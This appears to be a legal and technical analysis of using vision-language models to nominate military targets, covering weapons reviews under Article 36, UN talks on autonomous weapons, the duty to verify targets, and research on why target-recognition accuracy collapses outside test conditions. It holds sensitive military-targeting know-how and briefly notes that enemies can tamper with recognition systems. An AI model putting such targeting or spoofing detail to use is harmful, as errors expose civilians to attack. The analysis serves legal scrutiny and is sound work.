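In a longer article that Buchan cites, Klonowska implies that decision-support systems can be means of warfare, but concludes that they need a review if they are at least *methods*. This avoids most of the argument about "direct impact", since the question becomes how a force fights rather than what the software is. However, the Netherlands and Switzerland have said that a method is the structural way in which a force uses a weapon or means, as opposed to the tactics of particular units. By that definition, an armed force that routes most of its target nominations through a model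 has arguably adopted a new method, but Klonowska's approach would not cover one analyst who consults the model now and then.

American practice is narrower than either approach. The United States reviews weapons and weapon systems, but not other means or methods as such. The scope of review therefore depends on what counts as part of a weapon system. Buchan would include anything integral to the weapon, and gives the example of Iron Dome, Israel's air-defence system, in which an unbroken chain runs from spotting a rocket to intercepting it. A 1979 US Army regulation defined the system more narrowly, limiting it to components with "a direct injuring or damaging effect".

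Suppose an armed force takes one VLM, with identical weights, and puts it to three uses. The table applies each approach to them.

| Use of the VLM | Buchan: means of warfare | Klonowska: four criteria, or a method | US practice: weapons and weapon systems only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching an image archive | Review only if the results feed targeting | Review only if the search supports decisions in hostilities | No review |
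| Nominating targets to a human | Review | Review | Probably no review, since a person stands between the model and the weapon |
| Recognising targets on board a munition | Review, as part of the weapon | Review | Review, together with the munition |

Weapons review most clearly covers recognition software when it is built into a munition. The Netherlands and Switzerland have said that a reviewer must consider a targeting sensor when it is a critical component of a missile, and recognition software is hard to separate from the sensor. A reviewer could hardly judge whether a munition can be aimed at a military objective without considering the software that aims it, although the Army's 1979 wording, read literally, would leave that software out. The Pentagon also has separate testing rules for such weapons in Directive 3000.09.

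Archive search is less stable than it looks in the table. An analyst might ask the model for every airfield with new hangars in order to write an annual assessment of a foreign air force. A year later, a targeting staff might copy the same list into its database. The software would be the same, but its output would now be used for targeting. Buchan discusses a similar shift, in which a surveillance tool that a state develops for its police needs a review once the state decides it would be useful in war. By the same logic, the archive tool needs a review as soon as anybody plans to build target lists with it.

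The readings diverge most on target nomination, which is also the use closest to what Maven reportedly does. Buchan and Klonowska have the better argument. The treaty lists "weapon", "means" and "method" separately, and a reading that counts only weapons as means makes the second term almost redundant. It would also be odd to examine the model's accuracy when it steers one munition but not when it helps fill a list of a thousand targets. But they are arguing for how the law should be interpreted, not describing what states have agreed. In 2017 the Netherlands and Switzerland, two states that take reviews seriously, said that what counts as a means apart from weapons was still "up for debate".

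### What evidence a reviewer needs

Article 36 specifies neither a review method nor an accuracy figure. Reviewers assess whether using the system would be lawful, not whether it is efficient, ethical or worth the money. Errors matter to the review because they can make it harder for commanders to tell civilians from military objectives, weigh expected civilian harm, and take precautions, including verifying the target under Article 57.

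According to Buchan, the ICRC's 2006 guide to weapons reviews calls for a wide range of technical material. For a VLM, the relevant items are the training process, test results, computer modelling, the technical specification, how the system works and its likely effects. The reviewer need not be an engineer but must understand this material well enough to question the engineers.

The phrase "in some or all circumstances" means that a single overall score is of little use in a test report. For example, a hypothetical model might label 95 per cent of 900 images correctly in clear weather and 60 per cent of 100 images correctly in haze. Its overall accuracy of 91.5 per cent would look fairly good, even though it mislabels two in five images in haze. The reviewer needs the two results separately to say where the model's use would be lawful.

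Reviewers can approve a system with conditions. Under Australia's 2024 guide, they can find a weapon or means of warfare generally lawful, subject to listed "employment considerations". Buchan gives the example of an armed robotic vehicle that distinguishes combatants from civilians well at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less well at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer gives commanders a checklist so that they use the vehicle only in the conditions where it works. For a VLM that nominates targets, conditions could also cover the data used alongside the model, such as a rule that blocks any nomination based on an expired record, as the one at Minab reportedly was.

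A review covers the normal or expected use of a system, not every possible misuse. For a VLM, the expected use includes whatever phrases soldiers are likely to type. Since nobody can test every phrase, the reviewer can ask for records of the phrases analysts used in trials, test the common ones, and restrict target nominations to those made with the tested phrases.

Buchan describes four further obstacles with AI:

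- Developers often cannot explain why a neural network gave a particular answer, so a good test record may be, in his words, "more luck than judgement".
- Training data may be incomplete, synthetic or biased, and the system may behave unpredictably in surroundings it has not met before.
- A system that keeps learning in service can drift away from the version that passed.
- An enemy can tamper with it, or alter an object's appearance so that, for example, the software takes a school bus for a military transport.

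According to Buchan, the technical experts must satisfy the reviewer on these points. If they fail, the reviewer can limit the system to defensive use or to stable and predictable surroundings, or require direct human control throughout. If such limits are impossible or inadequate, the system should not enter service.

This duty still applies when a state buys a model from a company. The ICRC's guide states explicitly that a purchasing state must conduct its own review and cannot rely on the seller's view of the law or on another state's evaluation. McClelland warned that sellers "may well make impressive assertions" about accuracy. His warning is especially relevant to general-purpose VLMs, whose developers publish scores on benchmarks mostly unrelated to armoured vehicles or satellite images. An armed force may also combine the model with sensors and weapons that the developer never considered.

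Surveillance raises separate legal issues, since Article 36 extends to human rights law. If a force expects to use a system to watch a population at large, Buchan suggests that the reviewer identify the effect on civilians' privacy and require commanders to consider limiting the scope, duration and intensity of the surveillance. Accuracy figures are little help in assessing this effect, because a model that recognised every person perfectly might intrude on privacy more than a poor one.

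### When an updated model counts as new

Article 36 covers "new" weapons, means and methods. It is usually easy to tell whether an artillery shell is new, but harder with a commercial VLM. The model may receive new weights several times a year, and an armed force can also retrain it on its own images, rewrite the standing instructions that precede each question, or change how software divides a scene into tiles. Any of these changes can alter the model's answers.

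Buchan argues that an existing system becomes new when it undergoes a *material* change, so states need not review AI continuously. Giving software built to protect a state's own networks the ability to pursue intruders into the intruders' own networks is a material change, but making a drone smaller and lighter to save fuel is not. He judges each change on its facts. The ICRC's guide similarly refers to a weapon "modified in a way that alters its function", though it also includes a weapon modified after passing a review. British policy is stricter on paper, since any change in use or capability triggers a further review.

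Australia's 2024 guide goes further for autonomous weapons, extending the review across the whole lifecycle, from inception through acquisition to use in service. Buchan says a 2023 article on reviews of autonomous weapons by Copeland, Liivoja and Sanders, specialists in the law of new weapons, also takes this approach. A lifecycle review can pick up problems that arise without any change to the software, which a strict material-change test would miss. For example, if an enemy starts parking launchers inside civilian lorries, a model's error rate may rise even though its weights have not changed since it passed review.

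Continuous review requires substantial resources, though, and most states do not appear to conduct even one review. A legal team required to re-examine every minor update might start approving updates without reading the documentation.

The material-change test is difficult to apply because nobody can tell from an update's description whether the update is material. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an update raises a model's overall accuracy from 90 to 92 per cent but also raises the share of ambulances it labels as military trucks from 2 to 6 per cent. This is a serious change legally, because the model now exposes three times as many ambulances to being nominated as targets. Yet the developer would describe the update as an improvement, and a reviewer who looked only at function would approve it because the model still labels vehicles.

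The two positions could be closer in practice than they are on paper. A force could rerun a fixed set of tests after every update, and at intervals on new images from the field, and request a new legal review when any result crosses a limit set in the original one. This satisfies Buchan's requirement of a material change and gives most of the protection that Australia wants. It works only if the force controls when updates arrive, because otherwise the supplier could replace the model overnight and leave the force using an untested version.

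### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

States have discussed rules for autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties. Since 2024, the treaty's Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) has worked from a draft that its Dutch chair repeatedly revised. The group's *Rolling text* (2025) defines these weapons much as Blanchard and Bruun do, and adds that a weapon counts as autonomous even if a person sets the target's parameters beforehand. Under this definition, a soldier who types "T-72 tank", launches a munition and leaves it to find one has used an autonomous weapon. The December 2025 text does not mention decision support, and it does not cover a VLM that recommends a tank to an officer as a target.

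Several of its provisions would suit decision support anyway. Under the text, states should test these weapons in realistic simulations, take steps against automation bias, and review any modification with "a significant impact" on how a weapon identifies or selects targets. The review provision is close to Buchan's test, but it explicitly includes target identification, so the update that mislabels more ambulances would probably fall under it.

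A revised rolling text followed on 5 June 2026 and a draft final report in July, according to the document list of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The mandate covered autonomous weapons throughout. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes the July draft as requiring adequate predictability and reliability in identifying, selecting and engaging targets, with testing in "realistic and variable operational environments". The ICRC welcomed this but objected that the draft no longer limited targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A civilian bus may be a military target only while it carries soldiers, and a weapon that only recognises buses cannot detect when that changes.

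The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. According to the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of the preparatory meeting, the chair presented the report the following week. He listed a description of autonomous weapons, the role of human judgement, measures to reduce risk, and accountability, but did not mention decision-support systems. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. The final version may therefore differ from the July wording on reliability. Russia welcomed the report but said it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that each state should decide how to exercise human control.

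Support for a treaty grew over the year. In March, the number of states willing to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text rose from over 40 to over 70 within a week, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation. By the review conference in November, campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. But the CCW decides by consensus, and the conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia. Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations. The expert group will instead spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding.

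Decision support could be added to these talks, get its own international process, or have no specific international process. Blanchard and Bruun set out these options in 2025 and found that the similarities and differences between the two kinds of system could justify any of them. In *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, the campaign group Article 36, named after the treaty provision, calls on states to stop using AI as a basis for target recommendations until international rules exist. The demand covers systems that "generate, identify or recommend targets", which seems to include the detectors already used in Maven, so the armed forces that depend on them are unlikely to agree.

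## The duty to verify a target and how certain an attacker must be

A weapons review under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I takes place before a system is used, while Article 57(2)(a)(i) applies to every attack, whether or not a model is involved. Anyone who plans or decides to launch an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and that the Protocol does not otherwise forbid attacking it, for example through the special protection of hospitals. The rule is also customary law, so it binds the United States, which has not joined the treaty. Under the British manual, this responsibility falls on anyone with some discretion over how to carry out the attack, from commanders-in-chief to a single soldier who opens fire on their own initiative.

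The duty to verify applies to the particular object that the attack will hit. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, gives the example of mobile rocket launchers. Everyone agrees that they are military objectives, but this does not show whether the object a sensor has detected is a launcher or a lorry. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took the same approach in the Strugar case, about the shelling of the Old Town of Dubrovnik. It did not accept a bare assertion that enemy forces might have been inside the walls, but looked for credible intelligence about the specific target and found none.

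### Four steps to a verified target

Sari derives four steps from Article 57, which does not itself list what a planner has to do. They are gathering information about the object, assessing how reliable that information is, classifying the object under the law, and confirming that it is the one the attack will hit. Sari writes about autonomous weapons, but the steps come from the general rule, so they apply equally when a VLM advises a person.

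A VLM can contribute most to the first step. It can search thousands of images for launchers, describe what surrounds a building, or compare a current photograph with an old one, which analysts often have no time to do. The surroundings matter because planners must later weigh the expected harm to civilians (Quéguiner, 2006, *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*). But a VLM can only describe what is in the images, and no image of the white Corolla in Kabul showed who employed the driver. The Danish military manual calls for several types of information about a target, preferably independent of one another, and three VLMs examining the same photograph would still provide only one type.

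The second step is to check the information itself. The US Law of War Manual puts reviewing its accuracy and reliability first among the feasible precautions, and NATO doctrine has a separate stage for this, called quality control. For a VLM's label, the planner needs test results showing how often the model has been right about this kind of object in images like this one. The model's stated confidence is only another output from the same source, so it helps only if tests have shown that it matches how often the model is right. Planners also have to allow for deception. Yugoslavia used decoys against NATO in 1999, and Quéguiner considers such ruses lawful as long as they do not draw fire onto civilians.

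At the third step, someone applies the legal definition of a military objective to the facts. The label "rocket launcher" is strong evidence that an object meets the definition, since launchers are military by nature, but it is not enough, because the launcher may be a burnt-out wreck whose destruction would offer no military advantage. The label "house", "bridge" or "lorry" is much weaker evidence. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, describe a remote bridge that some enemy troops will cross, where it is unclear whether destroying it would hamper the enemy at all. A VLM will give a fluent answer if asked whether the bridge is a military objective, but the right answer depends on the enemy's other routes and the commander's plans, which the image does not show.

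Lawyers disagree about whether a machine may take this step. The ICRC holds that the lawfulness of an attack requires human judgement in context and that nobody can delegate this judgement to a machine. Sari replies that nothing in Article 57 reserves the work for people, and that the technical and legal parts are hard to separate because matching an object to a target profile is itself part of verification. But Sari adds that if people can feasibly verify the target with more confidence than the machine can, the duty to do everything feasible requires their involvement, other things being equal. The two views lead to much the same practice when a VLM advises a targeting staff with hours to spare, but to different practices when there are only seconds to decide.

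The fourth step is to check that the object on the ground is the one in the target folder. A legal adviser sometimes approves the folder weeks before the strike, and by the time of the attack a farm lorry may be parked where the launcher was photographed. If a VLM correctly recognises a launcher in a new image, that may be enough, even if it is a different launcher, because any working enemy launcher is usually a lawful target. Recognising the type of object is not enough when the target is a particular building or person. The gunship crew at Kunduz found a compound that matched the description of their target, but it was the hospital. Quéguiner cites reports that American forces in Iraq in 2003 located enemy leaders by tracing their satellite phones, but a trace locates the phone and not necessarily its owner.

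Sari compares two weapons to show why visual recognition makes this step harder. The Israeli Harpy flies to an area and dives onto hostile radars, which it recognises by their emissions. Those emissions define the target category, so a match is strong evidence. The SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb, compares camera images with learned features of a target type. These visual features only stand in for the legally relevant ones, so a match is only as reliable as the link between them. VLMs have the same limitation as the SPICE-250, since a long tube on the back of a lorry is usually a launcher but sometimes a drainage pipe.

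### How much doubt is too much

Under Article 50(1) of the Protocol, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Under Article 52(3), an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as a house or a school, is presumed not to be in military use if there is doubt. This presumption may exclude many of the objects a VLM labels. Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, law professors at the US Military Academy, argue in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023) that the presumption does not cover means of transport, because these are not ordinarily devoted to civilian purposes alone. On that reading, it would not cover a pickup truck. Schmitt and Schauss think it self-evident that doubt can also rule out attacks on objects the article does not cover.

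The diplomats who negotiated the two articles in the 1970s left open how much doubt is enough. Sari collects the positions that states and commentators have since taken. None of them gave percentages, so those in the last column of the table are rough conversions.

| Source | Standard | As a probability that the target is lawful |
|---|---|---|
| ICRC commentary on the Protocol | Even "slight doubt" obliges planners to seek more information | Close to 100 per cent |
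| United Kingdom | The target gets the benefit of the doubt only in cases of "substantial doubt" | Unclear |
| Norway | More likely than not | Above 50 per cent |
| France and Spain | "Reasonable certainty" | Presumably well above 50 per cent |
| United States | An honest, good-faith belief, not "mere speculation" | None, since the test is about the basis for the belief |

Few military lawyers accept the ICRC commentary's standard, and their usual objection is that intelligence in war is rarely complete. Taken literally, the standard would bar almost any attack that relied on a VLM's label alone. The ICRC's 2009 guidance on civilians who take part in hostilities is less strict and requires the certainty that planners can reasonably achieve in the circumstances. The British standard is also qualified, because under the manual the rule on doubt does not override a commander's duty to protect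 their troops.

In July 2023, the US Department of Defense revised its Law of War Manual, which had previously rejected any presumption of civilian status. The Department now instructs commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. Nasu and Watts object that this presumption is broader than the treaty's because it is not limited to cases of doubt. The Department said at the time that the law still allowed commanders to act "at the speed of relevance" on good-faith assessments. The new wording sets no standard for the quality of the information needed to overcome the presumption. Read on its own, it might allow a commander to rely on one label from a mediocre model, so the manual's separate call to review the reliability of information is important.

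Schmitt and Schauss argue that "positive identification" is mostly a policy standard, not a legal one. American forces adopted the term for ground combat in Afghanistan and Iraq and defined it as reasonable certainty that a proposed target is legitimate. Governments can set policy standards stricter than the law. In 2013 the White House required "near certainty" for counterterrorism strikes outside areas of active fighting, both about the target and about the safety of non-combatants. Governments can also withdraw such safeguards without changing the treaty. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reports that the Pentagon has cut staff who worked on protecting civilians and scrapped a records database. Following the identification procedure also does not guarantee compliance with the law. Sari cites the legal scholar Merel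 Ekelhof, who observes that a formal positive identification may come from a single source that does not show that the object is a lawful target. A VLM's label could easily be that source.

### A standard that moves with the stakes

Schmitt and Schauss think the search for one threshold is a mistake. In their view, an attacker may accept more uncertainty when the target is valuable and must accept less when a mistake would do great harm. They express this as an inequality:

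V_DE · P_DE > V_UH · P_UH

V_DE is the value of the effect that the attacker wants and P_DE the probability of achieving it. V_UH is the weight of the harm if the target turns out to be civilian, and P_UH is the probability of that harm. They then break down the two probabilities:

P_DE = P_TI · P_KD · N_KD

P_UH = P_TM · P_KD

P_TI is the probability that the identification is right, and P_TM is the probability that the attacker has mistaken something protected for a military objective. P_KD is the probability that the strike kills or destroys what it hits. N_KD measures how closely the destruction is tied to the desired effect. The tie is loose if, for example, a deputy can take over the morning after a commander is killed.

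The formula yields a required level of certainty under two simplifying assumptions. Suppose the strike is equally likely to destroy the object whatever it is, so that P_KD cancels, and suppose the object is either the intended target or something protected, so that P_TM = 1 − P_TI. The attack then passes only if

P_TI > V_UH / (V_DE · N_KD + V_UH)

When N_KD is 1, an attacker must be more than 90 per cent sure of the target if the harm from a mistaken strike would be nine times the benefit of a correct one. If harm and benefit are equal, the threshold is 50 per cent, which is Norway's standard. If the benefit is four times the harm, the threshold falls to 20 per cent, and the inequality permits an attack on a building that is probably civilian.

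That last result is hard to reconcile with the rules on doubt. Schmitt and Schauss agree that nobody may attack on speculation, but a 20 per cent chance backed by solid evidence is not speculation. The legal philosopher Adil Haque, whose work they discuss, would set a stricter minimum, requiring evidence that clearly favours the person being a lawful target, and more certainty still as the target's value falls. Geoffrey Corn, whom they also discuss, borrows three levels of certainty from American search-and-seizure law: reasonable suspicion for military equipment and personnel, probable cause for objects that civilians normally use, and more-likely-than-not for civilians who have joined the fighting.

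Schmitt and Schauss warn against applying their formulas mechanically, because nobody can measure these values. Still, a standard that varies with the circumstances fits what states say better than a fixed one. Even under Norway's manual, attackers weigh doubt against the consequences of not attacking. The variable standard needs a firmer minimum level of certainty than the inequality provides, but with or without one, a VLM's label that is reliable enough for an attack on an isolated radar station in a desert may not be reliable enough for an attack on a flat in a city.

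### Can any of these become an accuracy figure?

There is a good case for setting a numerical requirement. Engineers can build and test to a standard such as "at least 95 per cent of the objects labelled as launchers are launchers", but can do little with "reasonable certainty". An auditor can later check whether the force met the figure. A figure set in peacetime is also harder to lower quietly during a rush for targets like the one that reportedly preceded the Minab strike. Armed forces already do this in part: NATO's target selection standards specify in advance how precisely a sensor must locate an object and how small the object may be. Sari thinks a system can implement the rules on doubt by holding fire whenever its confidence falls below a set level, provided a reasonable commander would accept that level.

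Taking a model's required precision from the law causes problems. Only Norway's standard suggests an obvious figure, and it would be absurd to require that 51 per cent of a model's nominations be correct. Norway's manual describes a commander's judgement about one object after all the evidence is in, whereas precision measures the share of correct nominations in a batch before anyone has looked at other evidence.

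A commander's certainty about a target can be lower or higher than the model's precision. Suppose a model with 98 per cent precision labels a vehicle a launcher, but a reliable informant reports that it is a crane repairing a school roof. The commander cannot ignore the informant just because the model is usually right. Now suppose a model with 70 per cent precision labels a similar vehicle a launcher, and radar has just traced a rocket back to that exact spot. The commander may have good reason to be nearly certain that the label is correct.

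Accuracy also covers only part of the chain. If the case for an attack needs the label to be right, the object to have military status, and the object under the crosshairs to be the one in the image, the probabilities multiply. With invented figures:

0.95 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.68

A model that is 95 per cent accurate here leaves about a one-in-three chance that the attack is a mistake. Improving the model's accuracy to 99 per cent raises the chance that the attack is not a mistake to only 71 per cent, so the effort would be better directed at the other two factors.

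A further objection is that Article 57 imposes a duty of conduct. The drafters rejected as unrealistic a text under which planners "shall ensure" correct identification. A planner who makes every feasible check and is still wrong may therefore have complied with the rule. According to Quéguiner, a planner who bombs a building on mere suspicion breaks the law even if the building turns out to be full of rockets. An accuracy rate would count only the second planner's identification as correct, so it doesn't measure compliance with Article 57.

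Average accuracy is still useful at the second of Sari's steps, where it works like an informant's record. An informant whose tips have been right nineteen times out of twenty deserves more weight than one who has been right half the time, but the record does not prove that the next tip is right. The comparison holds only if the tests resembled the present case, and Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, doubt that any dataset could capture every aspect of a battlefield. A force can sensibly set a minimum score below which it keeps a model's labels out of target files. No figure can be derived from Article 57, so weapons reviewers and commanders have to choose the minimum, and a label that clears it still has to go through the remaining steps.

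### What is feasible, and until when

States generally define feasible precautions as those that are practicable or practically possible given all the circumstances at the time, both humanitarian and military. Military circumstances include the danger to troops sent to check a target and competing demands on a limited number of drones. When Britain signed the Protocol, its definition mentioned the success of military operations but not humanitarian interests, which it added when it ratified. Targets that appear suddenly allow less checking. Quéguiner accepts a faster analysis against criteria set in advance, but only if it leaves room for real precautions. He cites Human Rights Watch findings that estimates of civilian harm in Iraq in 2003 usually worked well for planned targets and badly for sudden ones.

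The duty to verify a target lasts until the attack. The British manual gives the example of a headquarters that stops being a military objective once the unit has moved elsewhere, and under the Danish and Norwegian manuals, an attacker must still check a target that is on an approved list. Article 57(2)(b) requires the attacker to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. This requirement can apply even after launch. In April 1999 NATO described how a pilot noticed a church beside the radar he was attacking and steered the weapon into some woods. A VLM's label therefore needs a date, and a planner who relies on it should have the model examine the latest available image before the strike.

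Such a check takes little effort once the software is in place, which is why better technology can raise what the law demands. Quéguiner writes that Article 57 requires systematic use of the most effective means reasonably available, but does not oblige anyone to own advanced reconnaissance equipment. An army with only binoculars can therefore comply by using them well, but an army that has satellites and uses only binoculars may be in breach. The legal scholar Kimberley Trapp, whom Sari cites, goes further and argues that states must develop information-gathering capabilities in line with their resources. On this argument, a force with a model that can compare old and new images of every building on its target list would struggle to justify skipping the comparison. But a poor model produces false alarms and false reassurance, so any duty to use a VLM depends on the same test evidence as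 permission to use it.

Technology can also weaken verification. Assaad and Dorsey warn that speeding up the targeting process encourages reliance on unverified outputs. If software lets a force nominate ten times as many targets with the same number of reviewers, each target gets a tenth of the attention, and someone may then claim that checks that were routine a year earlier are no longer feasible. Sari accepts that an attacker may leave people out of verification when the delay would destroy the military advantage, provided the machine can verify targets well enough and the benefit outweighs the likely humanitarian harm. This exception could cover a launcher about to fire, but hardly a building that has stood in the same place for ten years. A backlog that the force chose to create also seems a weak excuse for not looking at such a building, although the treaty does not settle the point.

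## Why recognition accuracy falls outside test conditions

A model's test record helps verify a target only if the tests resembled the case at hand. For about thirty years, researchers in automatic target recognition (ATR) have found that their software scores very well on images like the ones it learned from, but often much worse when the angle, the scenery or the vehicle changes. Armed forces can't avoid such changes because they can seldom collect training images of an enemy's vehicles where they will fight.

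### The MSTAR benchmark

Much of the evidence comes from one dataset, MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), which the US Air Force Research Laboratory and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, produced in 1995 and 1996. Its images come from synthetic aperture radar (SAR), in which an aircraft sends out radar pulses from many points along its path and a computer combines the echoes into a picture. Radar works at night and through cloud, but a vehicle shows up only as a cluster of bright dots with a dark shadow behind it.

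The public release has more than 8,000 target images, according to *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024). *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (Dong, Han and colleagues, 2023) lists the ten vehicle types: two tanks (the T-62 and T-72), four lighter armoured vehicles, a self-propelled gun, an anti-aircraft gun, a truck and a bulldozer.

Under the "standard operating condition", the software trains on images from a depression angle of 17 degrees and then faces a test at 15 degrees. The depression angle measures how steeply the radar looks down. The test images mostly show the same individual vehicles, with the same equipment, as the training images. A network that has studied one particular T-72 from every side therefore has to recognise that same T-72 from two degrees lower. Deep networks have scored about 99 per cent on this test for several years,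 according to Shaya (2026) in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*

"Extended operating conditions" change something that matters in the field:

- **Angle.** Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf (2020), in *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery*, surveyed methods that had trained at 17 degrees on three vehicle types. Average accuracy was 98.15 per cent at 30 degrees but 76.32 per cent at 45 degrees. With only three types to choose from, guessing would already score 33 per cent.
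- **Vehicle variant.** The test uses different versions of a known type, such as the BMP-2s and T-72s in *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025). Networks do well here. A-ConvNets, a design from 2016, reached about 99 per cent.
- **Articulation.** The turret has turned or a hatch is open. This is not among the tests that Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf describe as the most common, so there is less to go on.
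- **Concealment.** Researchers usually simulate it by blotting out between 10 and 50 per cent of the target. This is cheap, but real foliage or netting also alters the echoes from the parts that remain visible.

Shaya isolated the effect of angle with a newer dataset, ATRNet-STAR, which contains images of 40 types of civilian vehicle in five scenes and at four depression angles. Shaya trained every network on the same number of images, 230 per type, so any difference in accuracy came from the choice of angles. Networks trained at a single angle scored 83 to 89 per cent on new images from that angle. Accuracy averaged 57 per cent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45 degrees.

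Adding more training angles did not help. A network trained only at 30 degrees scored 71 per cent at 45 degrees, but splitting its training images between 15 and 30 degrees cut the score to 64 per cent, because fewer images came from the more useful angle. More angles might help a developer who can collect more images at each angle, but Shaya did not test this.

A further experiment more closely resembles armed forces' reference collections, which cover most vehicles at most angles but have a few gaps. Shaya trained a network on images of 30 vehicle types at both 15 and 60 degrees, and of the other ten types at 15 degrees only. Accuracy on those ten types at 60 degrees was 9 per cent, compared with 22 per cent when the training images showed no type at that angle. The network labelled 89.5 per cent of these images as one of the 30 types. It had apparently learned to assign any vehicle seen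 from 60 degrees to one of the types it had been trained on at that angle.

This kind of error is bad in a targeting system. If the well-covered types are mostly launchers and the poorly covered type is a fire engine, the software will tend to report the fire engine as a launcher, and its good results on real launchers will make the report look credible. Shaya suggests a simple safeguard. The operator always knows the angle of the image, so software can compare it with the angles of the reference images for each candidate type and pass the case to an analyst when the difference is large.

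### Recognising the background instead of the vehicle

High MSTAR scores can also come partly from the ground around the vehicle, a weakness researchers first pointed out in 2004. Shaya erases the central 96 by 96 pixels of each image, in both training and testing, leaving only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. A network still names the missing vehicle correctly 73.3 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

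The ground reveals a vehicle's type because the collectors often imaged all the examples of a type against the same background, as Peng, Xie and colleagues (2023) explain in *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment*. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, found two usable cues in this "clutter", the radar term for echoes from the surroundings. The cues are the vehicle's brightness relative to the ground and the ground's texture. All the scenes are flat grassland, but taller, thinner or wetter grass reflects radar differently.

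A network that can identify vehicles from the surrounding grass does not necessarily do so when the vehicle is in view. Shaya's networks scored 98.5 per cent on MSTAR when they saw only the vehicle and its immediate surroundings, so the vehicle is enough by itself. Networks trained on whole images provide better evidence of what a network relies on. Peng and colleagues cite an experiment in which one such network fell from 98 per cent to 33 per cent when the researchers removed the clutter, and to 27 per cent when they removed the vehicle instead. Part of each drop probably occurred because the network had not trained on images with parts removed.

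Li and colleagues measured the reliance on clutter with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. Here the players are three regions of the image: clutter (C), target (T) and shadow (S). Let v be the network's score for the correct class when it sees only the listed regions, with noise in place of the rest. The contribution of clutter is then

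φ(C) = ⅓[v(C) − v(∅)] + ⅙[v(C,T) − v(T)] + ⅙[v(C,S) − v(S)] + ⅓[v(C,T,S) − v(T,S)]

The formula averages what clutter adds to the score over every possible order of uncovering the three regions. Across eight networks with test accuracies of 93 to 98 per cent, clutter accounted for 27 to 50 per cent of the total contribution. ConvNeXt-Tiny relied on clutter most and also had the highest test accuracy, so anyone choosing among the eight by accuracy alone would have picked it. When Li and colleagues evened out the brightness cue, reliance on clutter fell, but the larger networks still used clutter texture.

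Shaya used ATRNet-STAR to test how a change of scenery affects accuracy, training networks on two simple scenes and testing them on three cluttered ones. Accuracy was 96.8 per cent on new images of the training scenes and 22.8 per cent on the cluttered scenes. Networks trained and tested with the background blanked out reached 30.8 per cent on the cluttered scenes, so the background caused some of the errors. But removing it recovered only 8 of the 74 percentage points lost, and most of the loss has some other cause.

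Pretraining on more radar data did not stop a model from relying on the vehicle's surroundings either. SARATR-X, pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, matched Shaya's ordinary network at 99.1 per cent on whole MSTAR images. With the vehicle erased, SARATR-X still scored 79.2 per cent, compared with 73.3 per cent for the ordinary network.

People in machine learning often illustrate this problem with an unverified story about tanks. In the story, the army trains a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. The network works perfectly in the laboratory but fails in the field, and someone realises that all the tank photographs were taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart printed a version in 1992. The details vary, and the writer Gwern Branwen, who collected dozens of versions, found no record of the experiment and concluded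 that it probably never happened.

The computer scientist Edward Fredkin later wrote that the story came from him. In his account, a speaker in Los Angeles around 1960 presented a network that detected tanks, and Fredkin suggested that it had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. If he remembered correctly, the story began as an objection, not a finding. The MSTAR experiments are better evidence for the same point because anyone can download the images and repeat the experiments.

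### Two accuracy figures from the field

Armed forces publish little about how their recognition software performs, so two figures from an experimental US Air Force targeting program have circulated widely. Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior intelligence officer in the Air Force, gave them in remarks reported by Defense One in December 2021. The software had learned to find one type of missile in images from one sensor looking from the side. The Air Force then tested it on finding several types of missile in images from a different sensor looking almost straight down. It was right about 25 per cent of the time, but its confidence was about 90 per cent. Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and was more worried by its overconfidence than by its low accuracy.

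The sensor, the angle and the range of targets all changed at once, so nobody can say how much each contributed to the drop in accuracy. The change in angle alone could have lowered accuracy a lot. Shaya's networks fell to between 22 and 30 per cent accuracy when they were trained at one angle and tested at another 45 degrees away. Simpson reasonably blamed the training data rather than the algorithm, but a wrong label causes a commander the same problem in either case.

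The other figure comes from Bloomberg, which reported in February 2024 that analysts in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 per cent of the time and could fall below 30 per cent in snow. This is the more useful of the two figures because it compares Maven with people doing the same job. It still leaves out details such as the number of images, whether "correct" took account of false alarms, and how much accuracy the analysts themselves lose in snow.

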